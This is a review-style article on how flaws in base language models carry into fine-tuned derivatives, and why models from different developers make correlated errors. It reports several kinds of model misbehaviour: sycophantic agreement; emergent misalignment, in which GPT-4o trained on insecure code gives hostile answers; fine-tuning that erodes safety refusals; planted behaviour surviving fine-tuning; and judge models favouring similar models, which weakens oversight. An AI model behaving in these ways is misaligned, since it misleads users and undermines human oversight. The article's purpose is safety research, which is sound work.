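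Tuning cut the share of answers that agreed with a short false statement from 68 to 26 per cent for Llama, from 65 to 22 per cent for Qwen and from 87 to 37 per cent for Gemma. Yet of the ten attention heads that mattered most in each base model, eight or nine were also among the top ten in its tuned version. Pandere and colleagues strengthened or weakened these heads and confirmed from the answers that the heads caused the behaviour. Suppressing five heads in the base Gemma model cut the share of answers that agreed with the false statement by 83 percentage points.

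Training mostly changed how much influence the same heads had. The improvement was also narrow. When Pandere and colleagues put the same false claim in a longer, more convincing passage, the tuned models accepted it 88 to 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as the base models.

Two other comparisons found similar reuse. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examined anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned versions shared about 64 to 66 per cent of their most important internal connections. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The heads responsible were already active in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after instruction tuning. The heads that retrieve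 the correct answer hardly changed. Training can therefore strengthen a tendency from the base as well as weaken it.

Reuse has limits. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found so much reuse because they chose tasks the base could already do. They instead fine-tuned models on mathematics problems that the base usually got wrong. The circuits' components stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, and new circuits emerged. Many of these experiments used LoRA, so fine-tuning can reorganise a circuit considerably even when the base's weights are frozen.

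Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found larger changes in the components themselves. Before training a small Qwen model to answer science questions, they located a circuit of 297 attention heads in it. About 52 per cent of these heads remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 68 per cent in a version with further reinforcement learning.

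Much of this overlap would occur by chance, because the original circuit included more than half of the model's 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning the circuit had about 265 heads, and a random selection of that size would contain 46 per cent of the original ones. Supervised fine-tuning kept little more than that, while the version with reinforcement learning clearly kept more than chance would (68 per cent against an expected 51). The experiment covered only one model and one subject.

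These studies suggest that a derivative is most likely to keep the base's mechanisms where the base already performed well, and to rebuild them where the developer trains hard on something new. A fine-tuned legal model may therefore handle contracts very differently from its base but respond to flattery in much the same way.

### A security model with weaknesses of its own

Foundation-Sec-8B is a cybersecurity model that Cisco built from Llama 3.1 8B. It shows both inheritance and change in one derivative. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied how the model's instruction-tuned version judges whether a PowerShell script is malicious. PowerShell is a language that both system administrators and attackers use on Windows computers.

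Fetterman matched 293 malicious scripts with harmless ones that contained similar suspicious commands, and interfered with the signals inside the model. Most of the judgement depended on a short route from an attention head in the first layer to a few heads about a third of the way through the model. Disrupting this route removed about 77 per cent of the average score in favour of "malicious" and reversed the verdict in 87 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version, used the same early head and the same later layer, but spread the computation over more heads.

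The comparison was between two models, one trained by Cisco and one by Meta, from the same Llama base. Inheritance is a good explanation for the route they share, because two companies are unlikely to have created the same route independently. The comparison is weaker evidence about what Cisco's training changed, because any difference between the models could come from Cisco's training or Meta's.

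On a test of 74 matched pairs, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 95.3 per cent of the time. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec passed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts as harmless, although it had caught the originals, while Llama caught all 153. The misses came from a few kinds of rewrite, and Fetterman warns that the groups are too small to estimate how often this would happen in real use.

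In the misses Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited heads still detected the evidence of malice, but later calculations reversed its effect. Foundation-Sec seems to have come to rely on the usual form of certain commands, so it could fail when the form changed. Telling the model to judge each script by its overall purpose fixed one group of misses but produced others.

Testing the base alone might not have revealed these weaknesses, and other Llama derivatives don't necessarily share them. Graft incompatibility in vines is roughly similar, in that a healthy scion and a healthy rootstock can fail as a pair. Ollat and colleagues note that with the rootstock 161-49 Couderc, incompatibility can appear several years after planting. But an incompatible pair does not endanger the same rootstock grafted to another variety, whereas anyone who builds on Foundation-Sec could inherit its new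 weaknesses along with Llama's old ones.

### When fine-tuning removes a protection

Many developers start from a version of the base that its maker has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that training even if the new data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, widely used data sets. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, though the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

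Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. In another version, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model trained on those examples wrote insecure code but did not show the wider misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone did not explain the effect.

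The comparison with vines fails here, and the difference makes models look more fragile. A rootstock's resistance to phylloxera comes from genes in every cell of the root, which a scion cannot remove. Safety training adjusts a model's weights, and later training adjusts those same weights again.

Shiromani's measurements suggest one reason why safety training might be easy to disturb. Developers often do part of it through preference training, which moved the weights by only about 0.1 per cent in most of the models Shiromani compared, while supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15 per cent. A later round of supervised fine-tuning could therefore move the weights far more than the preference training that helped make the model safe. Shiromani did not test this idea, and a small company's fine-tune may move the weights much less than a major developer's. Even a large change does no harm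 if it doesn't affect the safe behaviour.

If fine-tuning easily removes a protection, many derivatives can share a weakness that the base model does not have. Suppose 1,000 developers fine-tune the same well-behaved model, and 400 of them damage its safeguards without noticing. The same harmful request could succeed against those 400 products, although it would have failed against the original model. The inheritance rate does not include this weakness, because it counts only flaws that the base already had. To find it, developers have to repeat the safety tests on the derivatives.

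## Which flaws of a base model survive in its derivatives

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to correct a flaw in the base only if the new training data is relevant to it. A model fine-tuned on contracts will probably keep the base's mistakes about medicine, because the contracts contain nothing that would reveal them. Some flaws, such as a fault in how the base splits text, survive almost any fine-tuning. The link between relevant data and correction is only a rough rule, and an early test of whether derivatives of one base fail together surprised the people who ran it.

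### The model-sharing experiments of 2022

Bommasani and colleagues expected, in their 2022 paper on repeated rejection, that models sharing more of a base would make more of the same mistakes. They tested this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and RoBERTa, an early language model from Facebook.

For images, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One classifier had to detect earrings and another had to detect necklaces, and the researchers counted how often both got the same photograph wrong. They built the classifiers in three ways:

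- from scratch, using CLIP's network design but random starting weights;
- by linear probing, which leaves CLIP's weights alone and trains a simple classifier on its output;
- by fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights.

For language, they adapted RoBERTa to four sets of English text, including film reviews, news articles and hate speech. They again used probing and full fine-tuning, and added BitFit, which trains only the constants that the network adds at each step and leaves 99.92 per cent of the base's weights unchanged. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

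They measured this with H, the ratio of joint failures to those expected by chance. The four language tasks used different texts, so no single text could fail in all of them. Here the researchers compared groups instead:

H(group) = Σ [w(g) × F₁(g) × F₂(g) × …] / (F₁ × F₂ × …)

F₁(g) is the first system's failure rate for group g, F₁ is its overall failure rate, and w(g) is the group's weight, such as its share of the data. Suppose half the texts are about women and half are about men, and two systems each fail on 15 per cent of the texts about women and 5 per cent of those about men, or 10 per cent overall. H is then (0.5 × 0.0225 + 0.5 × 0.0025) / 0.01, or 1.25.

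Bommasani and colleagues predicted that probing would produce the highest H, followed by BitFit, full fine-tuning and training from scratch. For images, the classifiers trained from scratch had the highest H even though they shared no base, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. For language, probing had the highest H, as predicted, but BitFit and full fine-tuning scored about the same, even though BitFit changes less than a thousandth of the weights. The number of weights that models shared therefore did not reliably predict how many mistakes they shared.

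They explained the image result by suggesting that classifiers trained only on CelebA pick up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training protects against them. Another experiment in the paper supports this. Simple classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, although their error rates were almost identical.

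The experiments did not compare one shared base with several different ones, which is the choice facing a company that wants to avoid failures common to all its models. Every language model came from RoBERTa, so the differences between them show only the effect of the adaptation method.

Later work suggests another way models can become alike without a common base. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) trained systems built on different versions of CLIP to caption images and answer questions about them. The versions' internal representations grew more similar during this training. Each system connected CLIP to a language model with frozen weights, and adapting to that language model seems to have caused this convergence.

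H counts errors of every kind, so it can't show which of the base's flaws reached the derivatives. That requires testing the flaws separately.

### Faults of the tokenizer and architecture

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The base model learns a set of weights for each piece. Developers nearly always keep the tokenizer when they fine-tune, because those weights would be meaningless with a different vocabulary.

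If a base model's tokenizer cuts Thai words into many tiny fragments, every derivative needs more steps to process a Thai sentence and can handle less Thai text at once. Fine-tuning on Thai may help a derivative make sense of the fragments, but it won't make them larger. Flaws in the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections in the network, also persist because fine-tuning normally changes only the numbers inside that arrangement.

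These faults most closely resemble a weakness in a rootstock. Practically every derivative inherits them by design, and removing them means replacing part of the base and training it again. How much harm they do still depends on the use, since a problem with Thai won't show up in a derivative that handles only English.

### False beliefs, gaps and habits

Training can change what a model has learned about the world, so a false belief is easier to correct than a bad tokenizer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a very simple model to explain when fine-tuning will do so. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. After each training example, the weights change by:

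change in weights = −η × (prediction − correct answer) × x

Here x is the list of the example's features and η is the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to its own feature, so if a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight keeps its value from the base model however long training lasts.

Large models are much more interconnected than this, and training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. But the simple model shows why a developer can't count on fine-tuning to correct an error that the new data doesn't address. Gaps persist for the same reason. If the base's training data ended in June, a derivative will have no information about July unless its developer supplies it.

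A model's answering habits are easier to trace than its beliefs. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, where many answers are equally good. When they asked a version of the open model Olmo-3 to choose a random popular butterfly, it answered "Monarch" all 30 times. It also chose the monarch in 93 per cent of 30 everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 per cent of trials, but it chose 42 in only 13 per cent of everyday settings that called for a number.

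Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it survives this rewording and shallow if it doesn't. They tested 4,442 such choices at each stage of Olmo-3's training. After pretraining, the model had deep preferences on 9.8 per cent of them and shallow preferences on 8.0 per cent. The later stages added mostly shallow preferences, raising the shallow share to 38.9 per cent but the deep share only to 12.6 per cent.

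Individual preferences can change even when the total stays stable. After supervised fine-tuning, 62.3 per cent of the model's strongest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer, compared with 20.7 per cent of its weakest. These figures describe the habits of only one derivative, so they are not a general inheritance rate.

Vo and colleagues also found that deep preferences were harder to remove, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Further fine-tuning for variety cut deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep preferences to begin with. If the two kinds started at the levels measured after supervised fine-tuning, 10.8 and 25.0 per cent, each fell by about two-fifths.

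*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance variation between training runs as possible sources of cognitive biases in language models. These biases are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. Pretraining was the main cause, and chance added a little variation. This fits the finding that base and instruction-tuned models share most of the connections behind anchoring, one such bias.

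### Two studies of social bias

In 2022, two research groups studied whether a base model's social biases and false associations pass to its derivatives, and their findings seemed to conflict. Salman and colleagues found that the biases persisted in image models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues found that most of the bias in fine-tuned language models came from the fine-tuning data.

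Salman and colleagues trained a model to distinguish cats from dogs on photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 photographs of each animal, none of which included people. A person in a photograph still strongly affected the final model's answers, whether fine-tuning had updated only the last layer or the whole network.

In another experiment, the base model learned to judge age from faces in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. The researchers then fine-tuned it on women only, with equal numbers of young and old. The fine-tuned model was still more likely to call a man old. Adding men to the fine-tuning data did not fully remove the association.

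Salman and colleagues also looked for false associations in models that nobody had trained to be biased. Models trained on ImageNet, a widely used image collection, associate chain-like patterns with fences. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with no fence category, and then laid a chain pattern over the test images. The model's answers skewed heavily towards certain categories. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected, so the sensitivity must have come from the base model.

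Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They removed the pronouns, but the model still recognised surgeons less often if their biographies had originally used "she". When they repeated the training with a version of RoBERTa that had no pretraining, the pattern of bias across 28 occupations was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Reducing the base model's association between jobs and pronouns also made little difference. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be labelled correctly as those whose biographies had used "she".

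The makeup of the fine-tuning data mattered much more than the base model's bias. A 10 per cent rise in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of correct labels for "she" to correct labels for "he". A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a rise of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio.

A second task in the same paper helps reconcile the two studies. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The model flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and it labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. They then removed every comment that mentioned any of these groups from the fine-tuning data. With pretraining, the model's pattern of bias still closely matched the original (a correlation of 0.93), but without pretraining the original pattern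 disappeared (a correlation of 0.09).

Pretraining therefore determined the model's behaviour where the fine-tuning data contained no relevant evidence, as Salman and colleagues found with images. Most of their tests used a feature that was missing from the fine-tuning data, such as people or fences. The biographies, by contrast, contained plenty of evidence linking occupations to gender, and the model learned the bias from them whether or not the base already had it.

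The amount of fine-tuning data probably also mattered. Fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand photographs of cats and dogs can overwrite much less of what a base model has learned than fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies. Ramos and colleagues describe an earlier study of vision models in which bias from pretraining had an effect only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased.

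However, new data that covers a subject doesn't always correct the base model's flaws on it. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the bias of the pretrained model hardly changed. The biographies probably still described men and women differently.

### Later tests of bias

Companies often adapt a language model with written instructions instead of fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias survives this. They gave models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. They used the same measure before and after adaptation, because mismatched measures might explain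 why earlier studies had found little connection between bias before and bias after.

The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a different test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The correlation was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. They warn against concluding from the earlier research that a base model's biases don't matter.

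A high correlation means the pattern of bias survived, but the bias may still have weakened. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent with prompting, while the pattern stayed almost the same. A company using such a model to screen job applicants would make fewer unfair decisions, but those decisions would tend to affect people in the same occupations as before.

Ramos and colleagues found no such regularity in images. They compared the biases of 29 CLIP models with those of the systems they built on these models, using 28 combinations of measure, task and social group. No combination consistently showed a strong link. This may be because training makes the base models alike, which would keep the particular bias of any one base from showing up later.

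A single bias score can also be misleading. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias of any model on photographs containing guitars. A developer who chose a base model by its overall score might therefore get one with a serious bias on the kind of image their product handles.

The later studies suggest that more of a base's social bias survives when the developer changes the model less. Prompting and instruction tuning preserved the pattern of bias almost completely in language models, while extensive training on a new task could replace it with the biases of the new data. Derivatives can also share a bias through that new data. If ten companies fine-tune different bases on the same slanted biographies, all ten models may learn to overlook women surgeons.

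### Memorised text

A language model can store passages from its training data word for word, including private details posted online. A derivative starts from the same weights, so it inherits those passages. Fine-tuning on customer emails or computer code is not designed to remove them, although heavy training may partly erase them as a side effect.

An adapter can't erase passages that the base model has memorized, and anyone who has the files can switch the adapter off. The base's developer may have only trained it to refuse requests for private information. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, so a derivative might output text that the base would not.

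This is reasoning from how the models work, and it doesn't give an inheritance rate.

### Hostile inputs and planted behaviour

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attacks worked better against a model when they were developed on its own base than on an unrelated one. Salman and colleagues found that behaviour planted in an image model could survive fine-tuning, though it was usually weaker when fine-tuning could change the whole network.

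Both flaws could cause sudden common failures, whereas a social bias does its damage gradually, which gives people more time to notice it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base can also help a trait to pass from one derivative to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that appears to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

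1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

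A student model often names the same favourite animal as its teacher model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favours owls also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in a small Qwen model they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Nief and colleagues obtained it for more animals by changing the size of the adapter. Before training, the Qwen model named a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4 per cent with a rank-32 adapter, but in only 10.3 per cent with a rank-512 adapter.

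The numbers carry a signal that people can't see. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists with the same frequencies but in random order. In the small Pythia models they studied, these lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. In models from the OLMo family they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, so the signal there depended more on the order of the numbers.

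A simplified calculation shows why a shared base helps. Suppose the teacher and student both start from the same weights, and the teacher acquired its trait through a small change to them, Δ. Let J be a table of how strongly each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is:

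Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

When a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves it at least slightly in the teacher's direction, and the trait may come along. If the student starts from different weights, the same training could just as well move it away from the teacher. Tang and colleagues note that the original study included a mathematical argument based on shared starting weights and that its experiments with unrelated models found no transfer.

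Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts a teacher model's internal signals in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they blocked that direction in the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions. The shifts they found in an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

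Tang and colleagues measured how much of the effect depends on a common base. They counted a training run as successful if the student ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often runs succeeded and how much the preference typically rose when they did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
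|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base therefore helps greatly but isn't strictly required, and it no longer helped consistently when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers. Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models, supposedly made from different starting weights, had the same ones, so they had to train new models to make a fair comparison. Labels could similarly mislead a buyer trying to avoid a common base, as they misled French growers when nurseries sold one rootstock under several names.

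Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually weakened when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. The student that named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers did so in only about 13 per cent once they removed its usual opening instruction. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training. Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with just 160 million weights. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

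Even if the effect depends on adapters, it could matter in practice because adapters are common. Developers also often train one model on text that another has written. If the two share a base, removing every mention of an unwanted trait from the text may not keep that trait out of the second model. Growers have a similar problem with fanleaf virus, which even a clean vine can catch from its neighbours. So far, though, most of these experiments concern harmless preferences for animals, and a more complex trait might not pass as easily.

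### The flaws compared

The table describes ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task and makes no special effort to remove the flaw.

| Flaw | Evidence | Does ordinary fine-tuning remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer or architecture fault | Follows from the design, since derivatives normally keep both parts | No |
| False or missing knowledge | Inferred from the simple model of Salman and colleagues | Only where the new data covers the subject, and not always then |
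| Habits of answering and judgement | Vo and colleagues; *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* | Partly, while adding new habits |
| Social bias and false associations | Salman and colleagues; Steed and colleagues; Sivakumar and colleagues; Ramos and colleagues | Sometimes; plentiful new data can replace it with a bias of its own |
| Memorised text | Inferred from how fine-tuning works | Probably not, and never from the base beneath an adapter |
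| Sensitivity to hostile inputs | Tan and colleagues | Not reliably |
| Deliberately planted behaviour | Salman and colleagues, in image models | Not reliably |
| Trait acquired from a related model's outputs | Nief and colleagues; Blank and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | No; fine-tuning on those outputs is how the trait spreads |

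## Why models with different bases can still fail together

Only some of the errors that AI models share come from a common base. Two companies can each train a model from scratch and still produce the same flaw, because they collect many of the same web pages, use similar network designs and training methods, and sometimes train on text generated by a third company's model. Similarly, rootstocks with different names can have the same parents. A company that buys two models with different bases may therefore get less protection against both failing together than it expects.

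### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests are useful for studying shared flaws because models can get a question wrong in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face.

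| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than at random | 100% | 97.5% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this agreement was associated with a shared origin. On the Hugging Face questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6, for a total of about 54 per cent. Random choice would produce 13 per cent, so models that shared neither still showed about two-thirds of the excess agreement found between models that shared both.

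The extra agreement between related models supports the component-sharing hypothesis, which Bommasani and colleagues' own experiments had left in doubt. But company and architecture only roughly indicate whether two models share a base. One company may train several bases, and many companies use the same architecture with different weights.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

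More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this agreement was about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points higher on Helm.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to screen applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random from 20 models by five companies, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75 per cent. Using different models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than using one model, but far more than independent decisions would have. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the applicants were unsuitable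 for the job.

### Models that mark each other's work

Developers often use one language model to check another's answers, and a checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

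The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

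Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key, and they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this was deserved, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

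In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The bias also extended to models from outside the judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove it.

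Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training may contribute to the similarity.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, examined one of those stages. They gave models questions based on common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and measured the correlation between the models' errors. It averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between small models from four developers. They converted these figures into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

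equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more models at that correlation could never raise the number above 2.5 (1/0.40).

Preference training raised the correlation between runs of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.80. Begin and colleagues conclude that this training causes monoculture, but the training may only make each model answer more consistently. The experiment doesn't show that preference training makes models from different companies more alike.

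### Hard questions and tempting answers

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with shared flaws. Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each model gets 10 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones wrong, and on any given question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 30 per cent of the test, so a simple calculation predicts that both will be wrong on 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). In fact, both are wrong on 13 per cent:

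0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13

The extra four points come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

A tempting wrong answer can also make unrelated models fail together. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose the same one 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. When two such models are both wrong, they will give the same answer 66 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), even if they have no connection with each other. That is higher than the average agreement on Helm, which looked large only because Kim and colleagues compared it with random choice.

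Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this problem in mind. (Garg also worked on Kim's study, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.) They used a method from educational testing, which gives every item its own difficulty:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier items, a measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The method treats each possible answer as a separate item, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers. After this adjustment, the correlations between models shrank considerably, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

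This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same falsehood, a question about it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which all use the same learning method. The forests seemed almost unrelated when the researchers analysed them without the other models. Their correlation appeared only after the researchers added models of other kinds, which were right on some of the cases that the forests got wrong.

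Researchers may therefore find a monoculture that isn't there if they ignore question difficulty, or hide a real one if they adjust for it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher counts as normal, and on which models and questions the study includes.

Jo and colleagues could not determine whether monoculture exists in the Helm data. On the Hugging Face data, a more detailed analysis sorted the models into two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects the models were good at. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there.

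Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This doesn't contradict Jo and colleagues' result, because Goel and colleagues compared hard questions with easy ones, while Jo and colleagues adjusted for every item separately.

Comparing pairs of models on the same questions partly avoids the problem, because every pair faces the same difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared pairs drawn from 38 recent models on ten sets of test questions. They measured how differently each pair wrote by checking how much space a compression program saved by storing the two models' texts together. They then scored how often the pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 as the level expected by chance. The score was 0.167 for the pairs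 that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote most differently.

The drop of nearly half is better evidence of shared flaws than the remaining 0.086. Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting answers, but they used each model's overall error rate, so differences in question difficulty could still raise the scores. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, difficulty alone would produce a score of 0.12 if each question had only one wrong answer.

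Kim and colleagues found 14 points of extra agreement between models with the same company and architecture, which is hard to explain by question difficulty. The 40 per cent agreement they found between unrelated models could come from shared training data, tempting answers or both.

### Forecasts by models and by people

Training data could give models from every company the same flaw, because the flaw may come from the people who wrote the text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes them as "a single oracle with noise".

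That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated, even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people make random guesses around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correlation between their errors is:

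0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

The 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, and the 0.04 is the variance of each person's guesses. Spiro compares 0.77 with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found typical among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared bias.

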